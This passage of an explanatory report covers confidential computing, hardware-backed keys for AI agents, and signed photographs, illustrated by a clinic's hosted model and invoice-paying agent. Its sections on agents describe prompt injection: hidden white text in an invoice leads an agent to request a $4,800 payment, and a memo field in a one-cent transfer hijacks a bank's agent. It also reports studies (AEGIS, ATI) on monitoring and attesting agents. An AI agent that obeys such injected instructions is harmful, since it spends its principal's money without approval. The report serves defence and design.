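Its weakness is physical security. A stranger with a server at home risks much less by opening it than a hosting company does, and nobody records visits to the room. Using the TEE.fail attack, the owner could forge a quote with the right root hash while running different software that saves every prompt.

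A network can respond by accepting only listed processors in known places, but it then gives up some of the openness that distinguishes it from a cloud company. Random routing would stop an owner from choosing whose prompts to attack, but it would not protect the people whose prompts reach the owner's machine. An open network may be good enough for public text, but the clinic should not send it patient letters.

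### The systems compared

| | Apple PCC | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | Anthropic and Pattern Labs | COCOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | In use | In use | In use | Proposed | In use |
| Whose chip | Apple; on Google's servers, Intel, NVIDIA and Google | AMD and NVIDIA | Google and AMD | No service yet | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Who checks | The user's device | The WhatsApp app | The user's device | Whoever releases the keys | The network's software |
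| What is logged or published | Measurements of all code; software within 90 days | Hashes of code, models, prompts and chips; code for eligible researchers | Open-source connection code; NCC Group's review | Design paper | Model hashes and the script that produces them |
| Weights identified to the user | Protected from tampering but not released | Hash logged, weights private | Closed Gemini weights | Would stay secret | Yes, by root hash |
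| Who could still see or change something | Apple, by approving a bad release; Google's staff, with physical access | Meta, through an unpatched AMD flaw; Meta and search engines, for web searches | Google, which controls chip, software and building | Depends on what Anthropic builds | Any machine owner with an interposer |

### Questions for the clinic's host

The clinic cannot simply move to one of the phone services. Meta's and Google's work inside their own apps, and Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple offered other developers no way to send PCC their own requests. Some companies do sell encrypted services to businesses. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, describes a product designed to protect prompts and replies even from the operator of the infrastructure. The clinic should put the same questions to such a company as to its present host, whose answers would be roughly these:

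1. *Who writes the software that checks the server?* The clinic's engineer does, which is better than relying on the provider's app.
2. *Can somebody read new code before it handles data?* Yes, the clinic's adviser does. For a single customer this is stricter than a public log, which mainly helps people who cannot inspect the code themselves.
3. *Which model answers?* The 8-bit Qwen2.5-32B with the root hash on the adviser's list. No large phone service gives its users a model they can download and compare.
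4. *What leaves the protected machine on purpose?* Nothing should, apart from replies and approved logs. A patient's name and diagnosis fit easily into a 100-character web search, so web search has to stay off. The adviser should also read the rules that filter the logs and error reports.
5. *What has nobody independent examined?* The firmware inside NVIDIA's GPU, for the most part. The clinic has to trust NVIDIA for that, as Apple and Meta do.
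6. *How quickly can the clinic stop using a flawed version?* As soon as its engineer deletes the measurement from the accepted list. The engineer has to learn of the flaw first, so somebody at the clinic must follow the makers' security bulletins.
7. *How much would one tampered server reveal?* Everything the clinic sends. If 1,000 letters a day went at random to 1,000 servers, a single tampered machine would process about one of them. The clinic's dedicated server processes all 1,000. In exchange, the clinic knows exactly which machine to inspect and whose visits to ask about.

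## Giving an AI agent a key it can use but not copy

So far the clinic's model has only written replies, which staff read before acting on them. Suppose the clinic now builds an agent around the same model to read and pay suppliers' invoices. Until now the clinic has checked the evidence itself, but its bank will have to decide whether a payment request came from the agent, and the bank knows nothing about the server.

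### Why an agent's identity is a key

An agent consists of weights, a program and some instructions, and anyone with copies of all three can run an identical agent. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness among running copies without tying them to hardware. Only a secret that an impostor lacks can distinguish the clinic's agent from the impostor's copy.

In many organisations that secret is an API key, a password for programs. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents identities of their own. A program sends its API key with every request, so any server that handles the request can copy the key, and a log can record it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call these keys a primary target for state-sponsored thieves because the keys last a long time and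 often open many systems.

An API key in a file ends up in every backup and every copy of the machine's disk. A key in the agent's prompt is more exposed, because whoever runs the model receives it, the conversation logs contain it, and anyone who can persuade the agent to repeat its instructions gets it.

The holder of a private key can sign a request without sending the key to anyone. In a simplified example, the agent's public key is the pair 3 and 33, its private key is 7, and the hash of a payment request is 5. To sign, the holder of the private key calculates 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 14. The bank then calculates 14³ = 2,744 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, matching the request's hash. Real keys use numbers so large that nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

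If the private key, 7, is inside an HSM, the agent submits the number 5 and gets back the signature, 14. It can get as many signatures as it likes without learning the key. But the HSM receives only the 5, not the payee or the amount, so it can't check either one if somebody tricks the agent.

### Where to keep it

| Place | What it guarantees | Certification | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
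| HSM | The key stays in the device even if an intruder controls the server | Usually FIPS 140, often at Level 3 | Signs whatever an authorised caller submits; side channels |
| TPM | The key works on one machine only, and the chip can refuse to use it if the registers hold unexpected values | FIPS 140 or Common Criteria for many chips | Slow; does not protect the program that calls it; side channels |
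| Key created inside a TEE | Only the measured program has the key | Rarely any that covers the whole program | Bugs in that program; the memory and host attacks described earlier; the key disappears at a restart |
| Cloud key service | The provider's HSMs hold the key, and a policy sets who may use it | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for some services | Whoever controls the customer's cloud account can change the policy; network delay |

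FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices and software that perform cryptography. An accredited laboratory tests a product, and the standards agency NIST and its Canadian partner issue a certificate for that version of the hardware and firmware. At Level 1, the laboratory mainly checks that the approved algorithms work correctly. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible traces. A Level 3 device must also detect attempts to open it, erase its keys in response, and identify each operator individually. Level 4 adds protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. None of the levels covers what an authorised caller asks the device to sign.

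Microsoft describes the hardware behind its Managed HSM service as "validated" at Level 3, which means that a certificate exists. A vendor that writes "designed to meet" Level 3 is stating only what the designer intended.

Certified devices can also leak their keys. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on security chips made by Infineon. ECDSA, a common signature method, uses a new secret random number for each signature. In Infineon's code, the duration of one arithmetic step depended on that number. Roche held a probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it signed, and worked out the random number and then the private key. The recording required a few minutes of physical access to the device, and the equipment cost about €11,000.

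The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 top-level evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. It affected the popular YubiKey 5 login tokens, the same company's small YubiHSM 2, and some Infineon TPMs. Some of the affected models had FIPS certificates. Owners could not update the firmware on older YubiKeys, so they had to replace them to get the fix. TPMs had a similar problem in 2019, when the TPM-FAIL attack used timing differences to recover keys from a certified STMicroelectronics chip and, within minutes, from Intel's firmware TPM.

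An EUCLEAK attacker has to hold the device, so a token on a desk is at greater risk than an HSM in a locked rack. The clinic should still replace keys on a schedule, because a certified device may not protect them forever.

### Microsoft's Integrated HSM

Speed also matters for an agent that signs often. According to Microsoft, cloud customers usually choose between using a key in the HSM, where each signature can require a trip across the network, and giving their program a copy of the key, which loses the Level 3 protection. To avoid this trade-off, Microsoft puts a security chip called the Azure Integrated HSM in each of its new servers. According to its April 2026 announcement, a program on the server can use keys in the chip without the keys ever appearing in the memory of the host or the customer's virtual machine.

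The chip only caches keys locally, and Microsoft warns that they do not survive a restart. Microsoft's documentation limits the feature to Windows virtual machines with at least eight processor cores and excludes confidential virtual machines. A customer therefore has to choose between protecting the key in a server-local HSM and protecting the program that uses it in a TEE. Microsoft says the chip supports TDISP, a standard for attaching devices securely to confidential virtual machines, so Microsoft may remove this restriction.

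The certification was also unfinished in April. Microsoft wrote that it had "engineered" the chip to meet Level 3, and its announcement linked to NIST's list of products still being validated. Microsoft's public code repository, *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, uses the phrase "designed to meet".

Microsoft published the firmware in April with an outside audit report, and said it planned to release the driver and other software. In October, Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle formed a working group in the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, to write an open specification for HSMs built into servers. They planned a first draft for the project's summit that month, with version 1.0 to follow. *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security* (Russinovich and Dighe, 2026) presented the open-source technology for Microsoft on 13 October, during the summit.

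Outsiders can check open firmware for mistakes like Infineon's, but customers still need an attestation from the chip in a particular server to confirm that it runs the published version. The clinic cannot use the chip yet because its host runs its own Intel servers, but an open specification could bring similar chips to smaller hosts.

### Releasing a key to attested software

The clinic's agent runs in a confidential virtual machine. If it needed a password to reach the key service, the password would have to be somewhere on the disk, where the host could copy it. Attestation gets round this because the key service can recognise the program by its measurements. The exchange runs as follows:

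1. The agent's program creates a fresh key pair in the TEE and gets a quote that covers its public key and a nonce from the key service, much as the program that signs the clinic's replies does.
2. The key service checks the quote as the clinic's engineer would, and compares the measurements with a list of programs allowed to act as the clinic's payment agent.
3. The service then either releases a stored key or issues a certificate. To release a key, it encrypts the key with the program's new public key, so that only this TEE can decrypt it. To issue a certificate, it signs a statement that the new public key belongs to the clinic's payment agent for the next hour.
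4. The agent signs its payment request and sends it to the bank with the certificate.
5. The bank checks the certificate, its expiry date and the signature, and makes sure that it has not seen the request before.

Releasing the key suits data encrypted in advance, such as model weights. For signing, the certificate is better because a thief who successfully attacks the TEE gets a key that works for an hour, instead of one that works until somebody replaces it. The certificate also means that no secret leaves the key service.

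Anyone who can edit the list in step 2 can approve a program that leaks the key. The clinic should require two people for each change and keep the list with the adviser rather than the host.

Vendors are building versions of this. Slides from the certificate company DigiCert show a deployment in which a confidential virtual machine produces a quote, records it in a public log, gets a certificate tied to its measurements and then receives the key to an encrypted model. The last three steps took about a second. But the certificate lasts 90 days, during which the software could change or an intruder could take it over. The output shown also lists only RTMR0, which mostly reflects the firmware's start-up events. A buyer should ask whether the certificate also covers the registers for the kernel and the agent's program.

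Microsoft has decided to add optional keys that an agent can use but not copy to AgentMesh, its identity software for AI agents. It will support AMD's SEV-SNP first and Intel's TDX later. An individual proposal published by the IETF would tie an agent's identity to a TPM or secure enclave. It is meant to establish whether an agent is the one that somebody enrolled and whether the signer is allowed to hold the key.

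### When a genuine agent makes a false payment

Preventing an agent's key from being copied doesn't help if the agent itself requests the wrong signature. Language models read instructions and data in the same stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call the result a hijacked authorised agent in *Attestation is All You Need*. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password because the agent already has its owner's permissions, and every system that checks identity accepts it.

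According to the talk *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), the security company Blue41 showed in June that a one-cent transfer to a customer of the bank Bunq, with instructions in the memo field, could hijack the bank's AI agent. Running the agent in an attested TEE would not have kept it from reading the memo, because a TEE protects a program from the machine around it and the memo arrived through the proper channel. The speaker nevertheless presented the attack as an argument for attested TEEs.

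Suppose the clinic receives a genuine-looking invoice for $312 from its glove supplier. The invoice also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on the white page, to pay $4,800 to a new account today because the supplier supposedly owes a partner company a refund. The agent complies and asks for a signature.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Quote from the listed processor, with a fresh nonce | Pass |
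| Measurements of the kernel, program and weights | Pass |
| Certificate in date and issued to the clinic's payment agent | Pass |
| Signature on the payment request | Pass |
| Payee on the clinic's list of approved accounts | **Fail** |
| Amount within the $500 limit for automatic payments | **Fail** |

The first four rows come from the hardware, and all are correct. The clinic's own agent, running the approved software, did sign this request. Only the last two checks concern the payment itself, so without them the bank would send the money.

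### Limits on what the key may sign

An injected instruction can override limits that the clinic writes into the agent's instructions, so the limits have to be enforced by a component the model cannot override. That component has to receive the whole request, because an ordinary HSM that receives only a hash cannot apply a payment limit.

One solution is to put a small signing program between the agent and the key. The program receives the payee, amount and invoice number as separate fields, checks them against fixed rules, builds the payment request itself, and then signs it. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes this arrangement for agents that spend cryptocurrency. The signer runs in a TEE, so its attestation covers the rules as well as the key. The company overstates the security when it claims that no human or cloud provider can ever reach the key, given the attacks on TEEs since 2025.

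As with the guardrail wrapper, an agent that can run commands should not share a TEE with the signer, because the agent could read the key or change the rules. Documentation for *Remote Attestation Protocol*, a small open project, describes a planned design in which the planner and its tools stay outside as untrusted code and send requests to a protected service that holds the master key.

The limits should depend on how much the clinic can afford to lose. Suppose the signer allows $500 per payment and $2,000 a day, and the clinic reviews its bank statement after every five working days. If the signer accepts any payee, an attacker can take four payments of $500 a day, or $10,000 before the next review. If it accepts only approved accounts, the attacker gets nothing without controlling one of them. The list of approved accounts therefore protects the clinic more than the limit on amounts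 does, and a person should have to approve any change to it.

Larger payments should also need a person's approval. The approver has to see the payee and amount that the signer will use, because a summary written by a hijacked agent could mislead them. The approval should be signed with a separate key, for example one in the approver's phone, so that someone who controls the server can't forge it. Requests should be infrequent, because people who approve 50 routine payments a day tend to stop reading them.

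Aryan (2026), in *AI agents must be given limited access to network*, reports the same principle from Mike Yeh, a Microsoft executive, who says an agent should by default have the least privilege its task requires. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that several steps, each permitted, can together produce an outcome that nobody approved, so the clinic needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment.

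Li and colleagues try to apply limits of this kind to everything an agent does on a shared research computer. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile of the files, network addresses and tools its task needs, along with a limit on how much data it can send out. Monitoring software on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed reports to a central checker, which can slow the agent down, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials. AEGIS detected all four types of attack the team built, usually in under a second, with no false alarms on the harmless tasks tested. The profiles alone caught 75% of attacks. Detecting the rest required matching known patterns of injected text, which an attacker could probably avoid by rewording the text.

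Li and colleagues call this "behavioural attestation", but it records actions rather than measurements of software. It also detects an action only after it has begun. That helps against an agent that copies files slowly, but a payment could go through within a second, so the signer still has to check before it signs.

### Checking another organisation's agent

The bank may have its own agent, which talks to the clinic's. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a way for each organisation to check the other's agents without a shared central authority. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and the two exchange only the public keys that verify those certificates. A certificate can list the approved model and tools, and a hash of the system prompt. With each request, the agent must send a signed report of what it is currently running, which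 the receiver compares with the list. Nguyen and Husain found no open-source tool that let a receiving organisation do this.

They tested the idea in a simulation of eight universities' offices, with 14 attacks and five language models. Each attack had five wordings and three repetitions per model. They turned on the checks one group at a time and had a panel of models judge whether each attack was stopped.

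| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% |
| System prompt altered | 27% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Processed transaction submitted again | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation orders another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. The model swap shows why outside checks are needed, because the replacement model did the job and nothing in its behaviour revealed the change.

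The prompt injection result matches the clinic example. The checks made no difference, and resistance depended entirely on the model. Two models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it 93% of the time. Most of the five were small models from 2024, so newer ones might do better, but a bank can hardly rely on its customers to choose a resistant model.

The other figures deserve somewhat less weight. All the organisations ran in one process on one computer, as did the code that reported the agent's model, tools and prompt. A host that lied about its configuration would pass every check, as Nguyen and Husain acknowledge. They suggest TPMs or TEEs as a remedy but did not build it. For three attacks, they measured only two of the five stages and inferred the rest. On the 11 attacks they measured at every stage, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Rates for attacks that no check targeted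 still moved by 10 to 25 points between stages, which suggests how noisy the measurements are.

The figure for repeated transactions was 75% because the rule looked for a transaction number in what the agent wrote to the database, and some models left the number out. The clinic's signer should therefore take the invoice number from a required field and refuse any request without one.

### Records that tie an action to a machine

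If a false payment goes through, the clinic and its bank will want to know what signed it. ATI keeps a log in which each entry names the agent, model, time and tool, and contains a hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry breaks the chain, but deleting entries from the end does not. Anyone with the organisation's logging key could also forge an entire log. Keeping that key in an HSM and regularly copying the latest hash outside the organisation would make both kinds of tampering harder. For payments, the bank's own records serve as the outside copy.

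Like the hosting company's logs, these entries come from the software in doubt. Sokolov proposes attaching a reference to a fresh attestation to each record, using the roles and evidence formats of the internet's attestation standards. A reviewer then judges separately whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and whether the platform was attested, contested (its measurements did not match) or expired (the evidence was stale). Sokolov considers "authorised but contested" the most interesting failure, because the agent's own record shows no problem even though the platform's measurements did not match.

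The $4,800 payment would get the best pair of verdicts, authorised and attested, because the agent had authority to make payments and the platform was genuine. The record becomes informative only if the policy requires a named person to approve payments to new accounts. The verdict would then be "unauthorised", because that approval is missing. Sokolov's experiment did not test the authorisation verdicts, since it used a made-up record that was authorised from the start.

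Because a model's output varies from run to run, a reviewer also can't expect the same invoice to fool the agent again.

### Copies, restarts and sub-agents

The same agent configuration can run as thousands of instances at once (Otsuka et al.). If they share one key, the log cannot show which of them made a payment, and the clinic cannot stop one without stopping all. If each TEE creates its own key, every instance has a separate certificate. SPIFFE, an established system for identifying programs, similarly gives each running program its own short-lived credential after checking what it is.

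Separate keys make spending limits easier to exceed, though. If the clinic runs three copies of its agent at the end of the month, and each has its own signer with a $2,000 daily limit, together they can spend $6,000 a day. The host could also start extra copies and give them all the same invoice, and each would pay it. Attestation wouldn't prevent this, because it shows that a program is the approved one but not that it is the only copy running. The daily total and the list of paid invoices therefore belong in one place that all copies must use, such as the bank or a single signer. The key service should also cap the number of valid certificates.

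A restart can have the same effect. If the signer keeps its running total in the TEE's memory, a restart erases the total along with the key, so a host that restarts the machine every hour gets a new daily allowance each time. Losing the key is harmless by comparison, because the program creates another, attests again and gets a new certificate, while the old certificate expires unused.

An agent may also start sub-agents to do part of its work. Each handover must narrow the permissions, a rule that Otsuka and colleagues describe. If the clinic's payment agent starts a sub-agent to read invoices, the sub-agent's certificate should let it open the invoice folder and nothing else. Then a sub-agent hijacked by the white text cannot sign a payment. It can still pass a false account number to the payment agent, so the list of approved accounts has to apply to that agent's payments as well.

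The bank should be able to follow the chain from the sub-agent's certificate to the payment agent's and then to the person at the clinic who granted the authority. OAuth, the common system for letting one program act for a user, handles a single handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several handovers. ATI avoids this problem in its simulation because one checkpoint handles every request from start to finish. ATI also checks an agent's configuration only when a request first enters the network, so it doesn't check the configurations of agents further along the chain. Until a standard exists, the clinic can keep the chain short by letting sub-agents read and prepare but not sign.

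## Signing photographs and generated media with hardware keys

A signed photograph can mislead people in a similar way to the clinic's $4,800 payment, which the agent validly signed although the invoice was false. The photograph's signature identifies the device or service that signed the file, but people who see the picture often conclude that the scene was real.

Suppose a nurse photographs a patient's healing wound with a Google Pixel 10 phone, and the clinic sends the file to the patient's insurer. Anyone can now generate a convincing picture of a wound, so the insurer wants evidence that this one came from a camera. The phone attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

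### How a C2PA record is built

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, divides a record into three parts. The camera app assembles them and embeds them in the image file.

| Part | Contents for the nurse's photograph |
|---|---|
| Assertions | Statements that a camera created the picture and how, a thumbnail, and a hash of the image |
| Claim | A list that refers to each assertion |
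| Claim signature | A signature over the claim, made with the phone's private key |

The insurer opens the file in a validator, a program that checks these records. According to the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), the validator looks for a signed record, checks that the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list, and compares the hash in the record with a fresh hash of the image. The hashes differ if somebody has edited the image since it was signed, for example to redden the wound.

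If the clinic crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new record and includes the original as a "parent ingredient". The insurer can then see the steps from the camera to the final file.

A camera may leave some data, such as the location, in an "exclusion range" that the hash doesn't cover, so that a user can delete the data later without breaking the signature. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro. A validator certified under C2PA's own programme displayed the false location without a warning, so the insurer can't rely on the location.

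Certificates expire, so a record also needs a trusted timestamp to show that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The software can add one later, as long as the certificate has not yet expired (C2PA, 2025). Without a timestamp, the record eventually can no longer be validated. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

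They also found that an attacker can replace one timestamp with another, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An honest timestamping service signs only the current time, so the replacement should make a picture look newer, not older. An attacker could, for example, present last year's photograph of a wound as one taken this month.

### What the certificate vouches for

The certificate belongs to a product, in this case the camera app on one phone. Since version 2.0 of the specification, C2PA has not counted people or organisations as signers. A photographer can add a name in a separate statement, but C2PA doesn't define how to check that name. The insurer therefore learns that a Pixel signed the file, but has to rely on the clinic to say who was holding the phone.

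How far a certificate can be trusted depends on who issued it. C2PA kept an interim list of accepted certificates while the standard was new, and froze it on 1 January 2026. The official list that replaces it admits certificate authorities that follow a published policy. These authorities issue certificates to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, which began in 2025.

The programme has two assurance levels, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines as degrees of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. The certificate states the level, so a validator can read it. Each product has a maximum level, but an individual copy may get a lower one, for example because the phone it runs on is in a worse state than the design assumes.

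Level 1 leaves makers considerable freedom. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com, says that Level 2 requires hardware-backed controls and that assessors often expect an HSM at higher levels. C2PA prescribes properties and lets the maker choose the hardware. A server might use an HSM for the key, and a phone might use a secure element. The maker has to show how it protects the signing key, the software that builds the record, and the image on its way to that software. According to Google, a Level 2 applicant also has to supply evidence that starts from a hardware root of trust.

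Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on makers' own reports, and that nobody examines the product's source code or how it works. The insurer can treat Level 2 as evidence of careful design, but not as the result of an attack test.

### One photograph on a Pixel 10

The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe Google's design, which produces the nurse's record as follows:

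1. The phone's Titan M2 chip, a secure element, creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. The phone asks Google's certificate authority to certify the public key, and sends an attestation with the request. Android calls this key attestation. It shows that the chip created the key, that the phone is genuine and started an approved version of Android, how recent its security patches are, and which app asked for the key.
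3. Google's servers check the attestation and issue a certificate.
4. The camera app builds the record, and the chip signs it.
5. A clock in a protected part of the main processor supplies a signed timestamp.

The clinic's payment agent obtained its certificate in much the same way, from a key service that checked its measurements first.

Each key signs only one picture. If one key signed everything, anyone could compare the keys on two files and link a photograph someone posted under a real name to another they posted anonymously. Google's certificate authority also requires no user account and does not log internet addresses that could tie a certificate to a person.

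The protected clock keeps running without a network connection as long as the phone stays switched on, so the nurse can sign pictures on home visits where there is no signal. But the insurer's software may not accept that clock. In a talk on photo metadata, Bray (2025) showed a Pixel 10 record whose timestamp appeared as "untrusted". Bray also found that users could not switch the records off. The record named the device only as "Pixel camera" and labelled an ordinary photograph as "computational capture". After an edit with Google's Magic Eraser, the label changed to one for a composite that includes AI-generated material.

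### A Nikon that signed a picture it had not taken

The steps above protect the key and identify the app, but the app signs whatever image data it receives. *Signing Right Away* (2025), which proposes a more secure camera design, points out that signing software cannot confirm that the pixels came from the sensor.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. He then got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* reports that the signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen.

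Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It then told its customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers' pictures also lost their proof of origin. Despite the suspension, a Z6 III that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate.

The common validators did not check for revocation by default. In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues reported that Adobe's inspection tool still showed a forged Nikon image as valid, while another tool showed it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation, which the researchers date to November 2025. PetaPixel quotes Horshack as saying that Nikon had done everything it could.

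C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The standard only allows the validator to ask the issuing authority online about one certificate, which tells the authority that somebody is looking at that file. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend downloading a list of all revoked certificates instead, which reveals nothing about the file, but the specification forbids such lists. Until that changes, the insurer should use a validator with the revocation check switched on and accept the loss of privacy.

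### A genuine key in a compromised phone

In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image that C2PA's public checking site accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. A demonstration video on YouTube carried the label "captured with a camera". Buchanan chose Google's system because it had the highest assurance level (Buchanan, 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*).

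The keys never left the Titan M2 chip, but an attacker who controls the phone's operating system can have the chip sign any file on the camera app's behalf. Attestation shows whether the owner has unlocked the phone in the ordinary way. It does not reliably reveal a break-in through a security flaw, because the phone started with approved software and still reports the same patch level. Google's servers therefore keep issuing certificates to it. The clinic's quotes have the same limit.

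Young and colleagues judged the problem relatively tractable on phones because Android and iOS can detect whether somebody has removed the system's restrictions. Buchanan's result undermines that judgement for Android. At the time of writing, public tools could break into fully patched Pixels, and Buchanan had confirmed this on two older models, the 8a and 9a. Google can fix such software flaws, but Buchanan also forged signatures by interfering with a phone's hardware, and argues that updates mostly cannot prevent that on phones people already own.

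Buchanan had reported the weaknesses to the affected companies at least 90 days before publication. On the day of publication, the camera label disappeared from the demonstration video, apparently removed by Google, and Buchanan posted another video. A year earlier, Lynch and Hanna had acknowledged for Google that the security of any claim depends on an intact, up-to-date app and operating system.

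A Level 2 record still stops a forger who only knows how to use an image generator, but it is much weaker against someone prepared to compromise a phone. Buchanan points out that governments and forensic companies stockpile unpublished flaws, and they are among the parties with the most to gain from false evidence. An insurer handling a small claim might reasonably accept the record, but a court deciding whether soldiers had shot a civilian should ask for more evidence.

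### Signing at the sensor

Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image in September with the iPhone 18 Pro. It is an opt-in camera mode with its own signatures, separate from C2PA, and it moves the first signature into the image sensor. During manufacture, each sensor gets a private key, and Apple certifies the matching public key and records which phone the sensor belongs to. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* describes what follows if the nurse uses this mode:

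1. The sensor turns the light into data and signs them. In this mode, its firmware cannot alter the data.
2. The phone's security processor signs its own part of the capture record with a different key.
3. When the nurse chooses to develop the picture, the phone uploads this "digital negative" to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested servers.
4. A server checks both signatures and confirms that the sensor and the processor belong together, so nobody can move a genuine sensor into another device. A neural network also judges whether the data look like the output of an iPhone sensor.
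5. The server converts the data into an ordinary image with only basic corrections, signs it and returns it.

The nurse's phone then shows this plain version beside the normal photograph, and the insurer can compare the two. An attacker who took over the phone's operating system could not substitute other pixels without invalidating the sensor's signature. That should stop the kind of forgery Buchanan demonstrated, though researchers have had less than three months to attack the iPhone 18 Pro.

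The server works out when a photo was taken from signed timestamps, which the phone collects about every 15 minutes while it is online. If the phone takes a photo between timestamps at 09:50 and 10:01, the record shows that the capture happened within those 11 minutes. If the phone has no signal from 08:00 on Monday until 18:00 on Wednesday, the window grows to 58 hours. If the later timestamp is missing, Apple uses the time the photo was developed instead.

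Tom's Guide's *iPhone 18 Pro's Reference Image mode* reports that Apple criticizes C2PA's chain of edits as vulnerable at every link. Reference Image avoids this problem by certifying only the unedited picture. According to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), the feature was unavailable in China at launch, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could view and develop reference images but not capture them.

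InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarises an objection from developers who discussed the design online. Somebody can display a generated image of a wound on a good monitor and photograph it, and the sensor will sign the photograph. Apple's neural network probably wouldn't help, because the data did come from an iPhone sensor. Buchanan had predicted in August that Apple's control over its hardware might push forgers towards photographing screens.

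Sony's signing service for news organisations uses depth data to detect photographs of screens. The camera records the distance to different parts of the scene, which helps distinguish a flat screen from a real object such as an arm. Canon has also brought C2PA signing to professional cameras, with news organisations as its first customers.

| | Nikon Z6 III (2025) | Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro, Reference mode |
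|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the first signature | The camera | The Titan M2 chip, when the app asks | The image sensor |
| Known way to get a false picture signed | A fault in multiple-exposure mode | Control of the operating system | Photographing a screen |
| Remedy | Nikon revoked all certificates | Patches for software flaws; little for hardware attacks | Apple can revoke one image or every image from a sensor |

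### What viewers read into a signature

The insurer's questions go well beyond what any of these signatures can answer.

| What the insurer wants to know | What a valid record on the nurse's photograph shows |
|---|---|
| Which product signed the file? | The Pixel Camera app, at the level stated in the certificate |
| Has anyone changed the picture since? | No, apart from data in the exclusion range |
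| Did the sensor capture it? | Yes, if nobody had compromised the phone |
| Was there a wound in front of the camera? | Nothing, since it could have been a screen |
| Is it this patient's wound? | Nothing |

C2PA states that its records don't show whether the information in them is true. Golaszewski and colleagues criticize promotional material for sometimes overstating what the technology does. The clinic can fill in the last two rows with a hand-signed note from the nurse who was in the room.

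An accurate record can also discredit a real picture. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image, but if a website shows only a label such as "AI-modified", viewers may dismiss the whole picture as fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the area that changed, so the insurer could see that the edit changed a corner of the bedsheet and not the wound.

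A missing record is weak evidence of anything, because C2PA does not prevent someone from removing the record, for example by taking a screenshot. Lynch and Hanna cite research on what they call the implied truth effect, in which people wrongly assume that unlabeled pictures are real when only synthetic ones carry a label. Google therefore wants to divide media into files that come with proof of how they were made and files that don't.

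### Who signs generated media

Suppose the clinic also uses a commercial image generator to draw a bandaged arm for a leaflet. The provider's server writes the C2PA record and signs it with the provider's key, which the clinic never holds. In one of Bray's examples, the record for a ChatGPT image lists its source as "trained algorithmic media", the standard's term for generative model output.

Unlike the clinic's hosting company, which might gain by lying about what it ran, a company that labels its own output usually wants the label to be right. Young and colleagues consider signing in data centres much safer than signing on personal devices, mainly because data-centre administrators can be trusted and are motivated to run the service properly. They do not say which companies keep their signing keys in HSMs or run their signing software in TEEs.

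The choice between an HSM and a TEE matters if an intruder or a dishonest employee gets into the signing service. An HSM signs whatever an authorised caller submits, so it would sign a generated image labelled as a photograph. A signing program in a TEE could reject any file that did not come from the image generator, and outsiders could check this rule through attestation if the company published the code.

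Signing is harder when the model runs on the user's own computer. A TPM can hold the key, but the owner has administrator rights and can usually make another program sign with that key. Young and colleagues expect local signing to produce AI images without records and real pictures marked as synthetic, which could reduce trust in the records that data centres sign. People who run open-weight image models can also leave the label off.

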